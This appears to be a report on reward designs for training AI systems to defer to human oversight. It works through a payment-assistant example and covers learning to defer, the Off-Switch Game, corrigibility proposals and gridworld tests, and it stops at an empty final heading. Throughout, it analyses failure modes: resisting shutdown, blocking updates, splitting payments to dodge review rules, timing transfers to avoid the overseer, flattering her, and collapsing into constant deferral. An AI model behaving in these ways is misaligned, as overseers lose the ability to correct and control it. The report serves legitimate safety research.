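# Training AI systems to value deferring to human oversight: degenerate solutions and reward designs

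## What deference means and how training rewards it

An AI system defers to human oversight when it hands certain decisions to a person or asks a person before it acts. Developers might try to train a system to do this for two separate reasons. The first is that the person may decide better than the system does. The second is that people may want oversight even when the person decides no better, because someone accountable ought to make the decision or because a person who sees the decisions might notice that the system has gone wrong. Researchers have treated the first reason mathematically since at least 1970. The second is much harder to turn into a training signal, and a system can satisfy such a signal in ways that nobody wanted.

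The rest of this report uses the example of an assistant that approves a company's outgoing payments. It can pay an invoice, refuse it, or pass it to a finance officer, who is the overseer (in experiments, a program may stand in for her). Passing an invoice to the officer is a deferral, and so is asking her a question before acting. Coverage is the share of invoices that the assistant handles itself. Deference is the standing disposition to defer to the officer's oversight, possibly even when the assistant expects its own judgement to be better than hers. Abstention is a narrower idea, in which the assistant declines to answer and its score doesn't depend on what happens to the invoice afterwards.

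A log of deferrals is not enough to tell whether a system is deferential. Two assistants might both pass every payment above €50,000 to a human officer, one because the officer has the authority to decide large payments and the other because it makes many mistakes on them. Their logs would be identical. If an upgrade made both assistants accurate on large payments, the first would keep passing them to the officer and the second would stop.

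### How a reward becomes a policy

Developers commonly train such systems by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback may come from people, who judge which outputs they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer.

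A simplified round of training in the payment case starts with the assistant working through a batch of past invoices. A scoring program, the reward function, gives each decision a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant's internal weights to make high-reward decisions more likely and low-reward ones less likely, and the next round begins. Training produces a policy, which is a rule (usually probabilistic) that maps each situation to an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search over possible policies for one that maximises expected reward. The search uses only the reward, so the officer's reasons for wanting a decision have no effect on the policy unless someone has written them into the reward function.

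A degenerate solution is a policy that scores well on the training reward while defeating the reward's purpose. Suppose the company scores the assistant only on how few fraudulent invoices it pays. A policy that refuses every invoice earns a perfect score, but no supplier gets paid. The fault lies in the reward, not in the training process. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers often regard such faults, called goal or reward misspecification, as one of the main causes of misalignment. It says the evidence is mixed on whether they become easier or harder to fix as systems grow more capable.

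Real cases are less crude than the assistant that refuses everything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy reward used in training. A proxy is misspecified when it ranks some pair of outputs differently from the true objective. Early in training this may do little harm, since outputs that score well on the proxy also tend to be good. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs on which the evaluator had little data, and there the score diverges from quality. The survey hypothesises that this happens through compression, meaning that a single number has to stand for many things people care about, so quite different behaviours get the same score. The hypothesis fits deferral well, since a reward that records only whether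 the assistant passed an invoice to the officer gives the same credit for respecting the officer's authority as for getting rid of a tedious case.

### Chow's rule and the ternary reward

The oldest line of work deals with abstention. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting inputs to a pattern-recognition system and the relation between the system's error rate and rejection rate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work and gives two reasons to reject a case. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, as when an honest invoice and a fraudulent one look the same. More training data may not help with ambiguity. The second is novelty, such as a first invoice from a country absent from the training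 data.

Reinforcement learning expresses the same idea as a ternary reward, which Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, write as +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The number λ is the error penalty. In the payment case it says how many correct decisions one wrong decision cancels out. If the assistant has probability q of being right about an invoice, its expected score for answering is

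q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when (1 + λ)q − λ is above zero, which means when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

This is Chow's threshold. When λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training language models to abstain, derives the same value for that setting. When λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right about an invoice, answering earns an average reward of 0.4 under λ = 1, so it should answer. Under λ = 4 the average is −0.5, so it should abstain. A company can also choose λ based on the confidence it requires. For example, a threshold of 0.99 requires λ = 99.

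Older papers state the rule in terms of penalties. An error has a penalty of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c, and the system should predict only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, which again gives a threshold of 0.8. The two versions agree because c equals 1/(1 + λ). According to the same paper, the system only has to determine whether its probability of being right is above 0.8, not estimate it exactly, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

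*TIAR* objects that the ternary reward sets the threshold without regard to how difficult the training questions are. For payments, this seems like an advantage, because a fraudulent transfer costs the company the same whether or not the invoice was hard to read. The threshold should depend on the cost of an error, since the rule already accounts for the invoice's difficulty through q.

### Learning to defer

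Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed value, whatever happens next. In the payment case, the officer then handles the invoice and gets it right or wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, included the outcome of this later decision in the training objective and called the result learning to defer. Their model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker outside its control, and training minimises their combined loss, which counts the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes. They prove that abstention with a fixed value is a special case, in which the decision-maker has the same loss on every example.

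The paper's example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on one unpigmented type. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at that type, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the objective the form that later work builds on. In its simplest version, the system receives a penalty of 1 for each wrong final decision, whoever made it, and no penalty for a right one. The best policy then defers on a case exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose the assistant is 92% sure about an invoice and the officer, who knows the supplier, would be right 99% of the time. Chow's rule with λ = 4 has the assistant answer, while learning to defer sends the invoice to her.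 If the assistant is at 60% and she is at 55%, Chow's rule sends the invoice to her, while learning to defer has the assistant answer.

Mozannar and Sontag also show why training the model and the deferral rule together can help. A model of limited capacity that is trained to fit every case may fit none of them well. If it defers to the expert on cases the expert handles reliably, it can use its capacity to fit the rest.

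Later versions penalize deferral. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty c for each deferral, so the system defers only when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. With c = 0.05, an assistant that is 70% accurate passes an invoice to an officer who is 90% accurate, but an assistant that is 88% accurate keeps it. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to several experts, each with a separate penalty, and assigns the case to the agent with the lowest expected loss plus penalty. The aim is still what *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes as "allocating each input to the most reliable agent".

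### Why accuracy does not produce deference

Now suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time on every kind of invoice, and the officer is right 90% of the time. Each deferral then adds 0.09 to the expected number of errors, so the policy that maximises accuracy never defers, even if we ignore the officer's time.

This assumes that the 99% figure holds for every kind of invoice. If it is only an average, the officer may do better on some kinds, and an accuracy reward will still train the assistant to defer to her on those. But as the assistant improves, fewer such cases remain, and the deferrals eventually disappear.

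The officer may want to make some of these decisions anyway. She signs the accounts, and she may doubt the 99% figure, which comes from past invoices and could be out of date. Reviewing payments is how she would find out. In some cases she has information that the assistant lacks, and her reasons can be included in the definition of a right answer. If she wanted to hold a payment back during a dispute, for example, then paying it was a mistake and the assistant's true accuracy was below 99%. But this definition doesn't cover the case where she agrees that the assistant would probably choose better and still wants to choose.

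Learning to defer can work against the human the model defers to. Madras and colleagues count it as an advantage that a model can keep cases away from a biased decision-maker. This may well make the outcomes fairer, but training then determines which human judgements the model bypasses.

Adjusting the standard objective does not solve the problem. In the formula of Soen and colleagues, c cannot be negative, but it would have to be −0.09 or lower to make the 99% assistant defer, which amounts to a reward for deferring. Because the gap in accuracy is the same on every invoice, the assistant switches from never deferring to always deferring once the reward is large enough, so no value of c makes it defer only the decisions that the officer wants.

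Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a catalogue of research directions, define deference as an AI system leaving some choices to people of its own accord. It may do so even when it trusts its own judgement more than theirs about the right course or about what they will want later. They compare this to a doctor who is confident that a bed-ridden but alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask for his consent, and she expects him to refuse. She still has to ask, and may not slip the drug in with his other medicines, because the decision is his regardless of how good his medical judgement is.

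Critch and Krueger connect deference with corrigibility, which means cooperating with people who try to correct a system or shut it down. They argue that, to stay corrigible over time, a system needs to seek out corrections as well as accept them, particularly before decisions that could make later correction harder. A payment assistant that lets the officer reverse its decisions would still fall short if it raised its own approval limit without asking her.

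Critch and Krueger also warn against too much deference. If a powerful AI system ran a city's electrical grid and deferred to a single human on whether to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. The payment case has a smaller version of this danger, since a fully deferential assistant would also defer to a thief using the officer's account. They call for experiments to find the right balance between deference and autonomy. Their definition leaves open which decisions belong to the human, so anyone designing a reward for deference has to settle that first.

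A reward that departs from accuracy also allows degenerate solutions, three of which recur below. In always-defer collapse, the assistant passes nearly every invoice to the officer, including those it can handle. *KARL* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind into abstention under a fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1. In strategic deferral, the assistant passes selected invoices to the officer, such as hard ones or those that could bring blame, to improve its own score or record. In hidden uncertainty, the assistant is unsure about an invoice but does not show it in its answers, reports or requests for help.

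## Choosing what the reward pays for

A reward for deference must be based on something a training program can score. Some proposals reward only good outcomes and rely on deference to follow. Others reward the deferral itself, the overseer's approval of it, or adherence to a written rule. The proposals differ in who supplies the reward signal, which policy gets the highest reward, and how a system can get the reward without deferring as intended.

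### Uncertainty about what people want

The best-known proposal gives no reward for deferring. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, without knowing exactly what she values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off has a utility of 0.

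Take an unusual payment that is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, as far as the assistant can tell. Paying at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Suppose the officer always knows which kind of payment it is. She approves the good ones and blocks the bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the overseer is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. If U is the value of the action to her, the gain from waiting over the next best option is

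min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the payment example, they are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4.

The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99, paying at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the penalty for asking is above 0.1, the assistant stops deferring, even though the officer never makes mistakes and the assistant is still slightly unsure.

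The incentive to defer disappears sooner if the officer makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the payment is good, and suppose she misjudges either kind of payment with probability e. Deferring is worth 10 × (p − e) and paying at once is worth 10 × (2p − 1). If p is above 0.5, the assistant should defer only when e is below 1 − p, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. With a 10% error rate, she is worth asking at p = 0.6, where deferring earns 5 against 2, but not at p = 0.99, where it earns 8.9 against 9.8. Mozannar and Sontag reached the same rule for learning to defer. Uncertainty about values therefore gives an assistant good reason to defer only to people who know better than it does.

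Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Carey and Everitt (2023) report in *Human Control* that Milli and colleagues (2017) showed that systems of this kind may ignore instructions from a less rational person. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) reports a more reassuring finding from the same work, that departing from the person's orders does her no harm on average if the system's beliefs about her values are correct.

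Carey then gives an example in which they are not correct. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system assign +54 to the −50 outcome. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both values it assigns to that action, 2 and 54, are above 1. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases and reduces the average value by 2.5, which outweighs anything the person can gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty system assigns a higher expected value to carrying on. Carey remarks that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior (wrong starting probabilities) could produce the same failure.

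One reply is that designers should leave the system uncertain about everything that might matter. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, and a shutdown button is there for when those approximations fail. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command fixes his example and gives the person an expected value of 0.9. But this fix fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the command works. For example, a payment assistant might obey every order to stop but schedule its doubtful transfers for when the officer is away.

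The problem of fully updated deference can arise without a programming error. The argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is explained in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A capable system can resist shutdown, keep learning until it has nothing useful left to learn, and then act on its conclusions, an option that the simple game leaves out. If its method for inferring human values is flawed, those conclusions will be wrong, and by then a person's protest gives it no new information. For example, if the payment assistant's method treats the officer's hurried Friday approvals as her considered wishes, more data would make it more confident in a mistaken view of what she wants.

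Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that a system becomes certain of a wrong objective only if its prior ruled out the right one. He added that an objective 0.1% away from the right one would probably still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that a system stops asking when more information is no longer worth getting, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. The payment example supports Yudkowsky on when asking stops, because a small ask cost ended deference while 1% of doubt remained. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether a system could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct. The dispute is therefore about how good the prior and the learning method will be, which the theorem takes as given.

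*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a theoretical preprint, makes a similar distinction. A system that is truly uncertain about its objective prefers to defer, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the overseer is rational enough. For a system that treats its objective as settled, human override is a constant disadvantage. Clark argues that concern for people's welfare may not remove this disadvantage, because few people hold the override. In a company of 2,000 people, an assistant devoted to everyone's welfare would count the harm of sidelining one officer as a tiny part of the total.

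Astral Codex Ten points out that ordinary neural-network training has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human values. Russell replies that this applies only to systems built on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the game assumes a system already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building such a system is an open problem.

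### A flat bonus for each deferral

The simplest way to reward deference directly is to add a fixed bonus to the reward for every deferral. The developer sets the size of this oversight bonus, and nobody has to judge individual cases. The assistant then compares the bonus with what it loses by letting the officer decide. If the loss is the same on every invoice, it defers on all of them or none, as the 99% accurate assistant did.

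The result can be worse when deferring reduces accuracy more on some decisions than on others. Suppose the officer is 9 percentage points less accurate than the assistant on large payments and 2 points less accurate on routine ones. With a bonus of 0.05 for deferring, the assistant sends her the routine invoices, where deferring loses it only 0.02 in expected reward, and keeps the large payments that she wanted to see. Raising the bonus above 0.09 brings her the large payments too, but no bonus brings her only those, because any bonus that outweighs the 0.09 loss also outweighs the 0.02 loss.

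A large reward for shutting down causes a similar problem in Carey's example. The faulty version of the system shuts down, but so does the working version, and the person then gets 0 instead of the 1 that the working version would have given her.

### The overseer's approval

The officer could instead rate each deferral, giving +1 when the assistant was right to ask and −1 when the question was needless. Leaving aside how the payments turn out, the assistant maximizes its reward by deferring whenever the chance of a +1 is above one half. Unlike a flat bonus, ratings let her reward a question about a €60,000 transfer and mark down one about a stationery bill. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, list human feedback on deference among the training methods to try in a research agenda, but they don't test it.

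The weakness is that she can rate only what the assistant shows her. Hudson's example of a badly specified goal is a model trained to give answers that users approve of, which proves too sycophantic after release. Her ratings could similarly teach the assistant to present an ordinary invoice as a delicate matter that needs her judgement, or to hold back an awkward question when she is busy. She also never rates the questions it failed to ask. Auditing a random sample of the payments it handled without asking her would help with those, but not with questions designed to flatter her.

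Carey and Everitt call an overseer vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it. Under their formal definition, a controllable system must keep her vigilant, so it can't deceive her to avoid shutdown. But they acknowledge that such a system could still influence her mood or preferences, as long as it did enough good to make continuing worthwhile. An approval reward gives the system a reason to influence her in these ways.

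### Written rules

A written rule specifies which decisions are reserved for people. For the company, these might include payments above €50,000, changes to a supplier's bank details, and any change to the assistant's own approval limit. A person or another AI model then scores the assistant on whether it followed the rule. Constitutional AI is a training method of this kind, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, both published, describe how a model should treat human instructions and oversight, among other things.

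A rule that reserves some decisions for the human avoids the all-or-nothing behaviour of the flat bonus. Suppose the assistant loses 1 point for deciding a reserved payment itself and 0.09 points in accuracy for deferring on any payment. It will defer on the reserved payments and decide the rest itself. The officer's ratings could also make a more accurate assistant defer only on chosen decisions, but she would choose them case by case. A rule requires someone to settle in advance which decisions belong to the human, the question that Critch and Krueger left open.

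The corresponding degenerate solution is to avoid the rule on a technicality. An assistant that has to pass an €80,000 payment on to a human might split it into two payments of €40,000 so that neither has to be passed on. Hudson describes the general problem with penalizing a listed set of actions. The more performance a system loses by avoiding those actions, the more it gains by finding a technical way around the list. In the payment case, the loss of accuracy alone is a weak incentive to do this, but the incentive grows if the reward also penalizes delay.

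Writers of rules can respond by describing the purpose and adding worked cases. Potham and Harms do this in a training text that describes a correctable agent and labels short stories as true or false examples. In one story, a person tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They label this false because the agent pursued something other than the person's control over it. They also invent a word, "anapartistic", because they expect language models to have unhelpful associations with "corrigible". Worked cases make the splitting trick harder to excuse, but they also give more power to whoever interprets the text. If the interpreter is another model, the system being trained can exploit the interpreter's mistakes.

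### Deference ranked above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that constitutional AI and similar methods fold every norm into one learned score. Nothing then guarantees that accepting shutdown will win when it conflicts with the task. Nayebi's alternative is a set of five separate scores, or utility heads, in order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
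2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing what remains achievable on a set of other goals, as a measure of irreversible effects.
5. The ordinary task.

The system maximises the weighted sum, so the weights must be far enough apart that the lower heads cannot outweigh the higher ones. For example, suppose task values lie between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An assistant that pays without waiting loses 20 points on deference. It can gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 19. It gains nothing on switch access, because waiting already leaves the off switch alone. Waiting therefore scores higher whatever the task value.

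This gives a kind of deference that the Off-Switch Game could not. Nayebi's proof does not require the human to decide better than the system, and it covers cases where the two have different information. Earlier work by Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can weaken an ordinary assistant's incentive to wait.

The drawback is that, under Nayebi's main theorem, the best policy waits for the human whenever waiting is possible. The deference head gives the same reward for waiting over a €20 stationery bill as over a €2 million transfer, so the payment assistant would send every invoice to the officer. Always-defer collapse is the optimum here, and better training would only bring the assistant closer to it. That may be tolerable for a single dangerous action, which is the situation the game models. For a stream of invoices, the company would need a separate rule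 to determine which ones offer the option to wait.

Deference does not guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that a system can meet the corrigibility criteria and still leave the human worse off. His proof that the human benefits assumes a vigilant overseer and a harmless shutdown. Carey and Everitt explain that harmless shutdown matters because a system could make itself so indispensable that even an attentive overseer would never switch it off.

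For the one-decision game, Nayebi also proves an upper limit on the probability of failure when learning is imperfect. This limit rises in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in the system's planning, and falls as the gaps between the weights widen. Nayebi does not test these theorems in experiments and says they are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Someone would still have to train a usable score for truthfulness or caution.

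### Deference as the only objective

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *0. CAST* that training a system to be corrigible as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. He worries that pursuing the other goals will erode the corrigibility. Nayebi's weight gaps are one way to address this, if training can reproduce them accurately. Harms instead proposes Corrigibility as a Singular Target (CAST), which makes corrigibility the system's only goal.

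Potham and Harms describe the single objective as empowering a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control the system. A system with this objective would not resist shutdown or changes to its goals, would reveal its doubts, and would ask for advice before ambiguous or irreversible decisions. If the officer were the principal, the payment assistant would follow her standing orders on routine invoices and ask her before making a transfer that nobody could reverse.

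Potham and Harms use a story about a principal who asks for pictures of cats to explain why an agent with no goal besides deferring to human oversight would not sit idle. The principal's orders are part of her power to correct the agent, so ignoring even one of them would reduce her control.

Obedience to bad orders is a harder problem. In another story, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms label the refusal a failure of corrigibility. For protection, they look to human institutions, including certified principals, audits and legal liability, and they also suggest technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Those limits seem sensible, but they can conflict with the principal's wishes, and the single target was meant to avoid such conflicts. A thief could also still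 use the officer's account.

Potham and Harms hypothesise that corrigibility reinforces itself, because a nearly corrigible system would help its principal find and fix the remaining flaws. Harms has since written that parts of CAST are flawed and need a serious update. Self-reinforcement could also fail because small changes to a mind may not produce small changes in its corrigibility. If one type of neural network could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, further progress would require a different architecture, which gradual correction might not reach.

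The research agenda proposes training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to test whether corrigibility persists at larger sizes. Harms told Wilbin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs.

### Removing the reason to resist correction

Hudson's corrigibility transformation keeps the original task and changes its reward. It covers updates, which are changes to a system's goal made through an approved channel, and treats shutdown as one kind of update. A system with almost any goal has a reason to block an update, because it will achieve less of its current goal afterward.

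Hudson first gives the system a free option to reject updates, so that it has no reason to spend effort on blocking them. The reward then values each action at what the system predicts it would achieve if it rejected updates, and pays that amount whether it rejects them or not. Last, a small bonus δ goes to accepting:

reward = Q(action, with updates rejected) + δ if the system accepts updates.

Here Q is the action's predicted long-run value under the original goal. The system maximises this reward one step at a time because Q already includes the predicted value of later steps.

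Suppose the payment assistant can process the day's invoices normally, which is worth 100 if nobody interrupts, or block the officer's stop command first, which lowers the value by 5. Under the original goal, processing normally is worth 100 if the assistant rejects updates and perhaps 60 if it accepts them, because the officer may stop the run. Blocking the command is worth 95. With δ = 1, processing normally is worth 101 if the assistant accepts updates and 100 if it rejects them, while blocking the command is worth 96 if it accepts them and 95 if it rejects them. The assistant now does best by processing normally and accepting updates.

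The bonus can be small because the task is worth the same either way. The system also receives the bonus for being willing to accept updates, whether or not one arrives, because a reward for each update received would give it a reason to cause updates.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs no worse than the original as long as no update arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on staying unchanged for its own sake, and the performance result also assumes that the world responds the same way whichever goal the system has. The proof does not rule out blocking updates in ways that don't set back the system's goal, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel would set it back significantly. The transformation is also narrower than deference, because it would let the officer stop or retrain the payment assistant but gives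 the assistant no added reason to pass her an invoice.

Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. Each test compared it with a standard learner, with small and large flat rewards for receiving an update, and with an agent that could not reject updates.

In one gridworld, the agent had to cross two squares that each shut it down 90% of the time. One square carried a legitimate shutdown command and the other an illegitimate one. The agent could disable either by pressing a button, but was meant to disable only the illegitimate one. With both squares active, the transformed agents accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the 90% maximum. Agents given the large flat reward accepted it in 9% of runs, and those given the small one in 6%. Agents that could not reject shutdown were never shut down,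 and they disabled the legitimate square in 63% of runs.

The large flat reward gave agents 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal, so the best policy was to seek shutdown. The agents failed to learn this after early training that had favoured rejecting shutdown. Their poor result is therefore better evidence of how hard the behaviour was to learn than of what the reward favours.

In the other gridworld, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that avoided unripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 98%, 98% and 95% of test runs as fruit became scarcer. With the large flat reward, the figures were 96%, 88% and 74%, and the standard learner stayed near 5%. Agents that could not reject updates learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average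 of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for the standard learner. Similarly, forcing a payment assistant to accept every correction could teach it to keep payments out of the officer's sight. Hudson calls the results preliminary, and small networks picking fruit are weak evidence about language models.

### The signals compared

| What the reward pays for | Who supplies the signal | Best policy | Degenerate solution it invites | State of the evidence |
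|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes, with uncertainty about human values | The developer supplies the prior; the overseer's choices supply evidence | Defer while the overseer's decision adds more than the ask cost | Stop asking once confident; resist correction if the learned values are wrong | Proved in a simple game, with counterexamples from Carey |
| A flat bonus per deferral | The developer sets the amount | Defer wherever the bonus exceeds the loss in decision quality | Always-defer collapse, or passing on only the cheapest cases | Follows from arithmetic; Hudson tested flat rewards for updates, not for deferrals |
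| The overseer's approval | The overseer rates each deferral | Defer where approval is likely | Flattering requests; silence when a question is unwelcome | Proposed |
| Keeping to written rules | The developer or company writes them; a person or model checks | Defer on reserved decisions and follow accuracy elsewhere | Splitting or relabelling cases to escape the wording | Developers publish such rules; the worked cases from Potham and Harms are a proposal |
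| Deference ranked above the task | The developer sets five scores and their weights | Wait for the human whenever possible | Always-defer collapse | Proved by Nayebi, without experiments |
| Deference as the only objective | The developer defines corrigibility; the principal gives orders | Obey the principal and protect their control | Obedience to harmful orders or to an impostor | Proposed |
| The task, valued as if updates were rejected, plus a bonus for accepting them | The system's own predictions and a bonus set by the developer | Do the task and accept updates | Blocking updates where that costs nothing | Proved under stated conditions; tested by Hudson in two gridworlds |

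## Setting the price of a deferral

Designers who reward an assistant for deferring also have to choose the size of the reward. If it is too small, the assistant stops deferring as its accuracy improves, and if it is too large, the assistant defers on everything. The range that avoids both problems can be very narrow.

### When deferring pays

Apply the ternary reward's values for right and wrong answers to the final decision on an invoice, whoever makes it. The assistant is right with probability q and the officer with probability h. If the assistant decides, its expected reward is (1 + λ)q − λ, as before. If it defers, her accuracy replaces its own. It also collects the oversight bonus b and pays the ask cost c, so it expects

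(1 + λ)h − λ + b − c.

Deferring pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which means when

b − c > (1 + λ)(q − h).

The left side is the net bonus, and the right side is the expected reward lost by letting a less accurate person decide. This loss equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by 1 + λ, the difference in reward between a right decision and a wrong one.

Without a bonus, the assistant should defer when q is below h − c/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, h = 0.8 and c = 0.25, that threshold is 0.75. This is learning to defer with a penalty, written in the ternary reward's units, and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same rule for systems that pay experts for answers. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one, with an added term for the work the small model saves by stopping early.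 Because of that term, the threshold starts higher and falls as the task nears its end.

Shaikh also proves a bound on the excess cost of this rule that depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimate of its own success is. The payment assistant also depends on good calibration. If it estimates its chance of being right at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.7, it will handle an invoice that it should have passed to a human, even when the price of deferring is set correctly.

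### The shrinking range for a flat bonus

Now suppose the assistant is more accurate than the officer, who still gets 80% of invoices right. With λ = 4, the net bonus has to exceed these amounts to make it defer:

| Assistant's accuracy (q) | Net bonus needed | Room left below 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

If the bonus is above 1.0, the assistant defers on everything, including invoices it is certain to get right. In general, this ceiling is (1 + λ)(1 − h), and the range of usable bonuses below it has width (1 + λ)(1 − q), which shrinks in proportion to the assistant's error rate. Raising λ widens the range in absolute terms, but the bonus needed at q = 0.99 is still 95% of the ceiling.

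Suppose the assistant is right on 99% of large payments and 99.9% of routine ones, and the officer wants to see only the large ones. A flat net bonus has to lie between 0.95 and 0.995, so the developer picks 0.97. If the officer turns out to be right 81% of the time, a bonus below 0.97 is enough for both kinds of payment, and the assistant defers on everything. If she is right 79% of the time, even the large payments require a bonus of 1.0, so the assistant never defers. Raising or lowering the ask cost by 0.05 would also make the assistant defer on everything or on nothing.

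The developer could adjust the bonus after every upgrade, but would have to know both accuracies to within a fraction of a percentage point. This is the favourable case, because the assistant is better at the routine payments. When deferring loses less on routine payments, as in the earlier example, no flat bonus works. Training can also collapse into constant deferral even when the bonus looks sensible in theory, because of how policies learn.

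### A bonus for reserved decisions

The company can avoid the narrow range by giving the bonus only on decisions reserved for the officer. She wants to make those decisions herself no matter how accurate the assistant becomes, so the bonus can be well above the ceiling. With b = 2 and c = 0.25, the net bonus on a reserved payment is 1.75, and the assistant always defers. On other payments b is 0, and the assistant defers only when its chance of being right is below 0.75.

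This also limits the number of added errors. If 20 of 1,000 invoices are reserved, and the assistant is right 99% of the time while she is right 80% of the time, her decisions add 3.8 expected errors, compared with 190 if the assistant deferred on all 1,000.

The company could instead make the bonus rise with the size of the payment. But errors on large payments also cost more, so when the assistant is more accurate than the human overseer, the accuracy part of the reward discourages deferring most on the payments she most wants to see. To offset this, the bonus has to grow at least as fast as the cost of an error. With λ = 99, q = 0.99 and h = 0.8, the net bonus has to exceed 19.

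Either way, someone has to specify which cases earn the bonus. If the list covers only payments above €50,000, the assistant will decide a €5,000 payment to an unknown supplier on accuracy alone, even if the officer would have wanted to approve the new relationship herself. A bonus for each deferral also gives the assistant an incentive to create more reserved cases, for example by splitting a €200,000 payment into three of about €67,000 and collecting the bonus three times. Penalising the assistant for deciding a reserved payment itself removes this incentive and has the same effect in the inequality as an equal bonus for deferring. However, it brings back the incentive to split payments until they fall below the limit.

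### The Oversight Game

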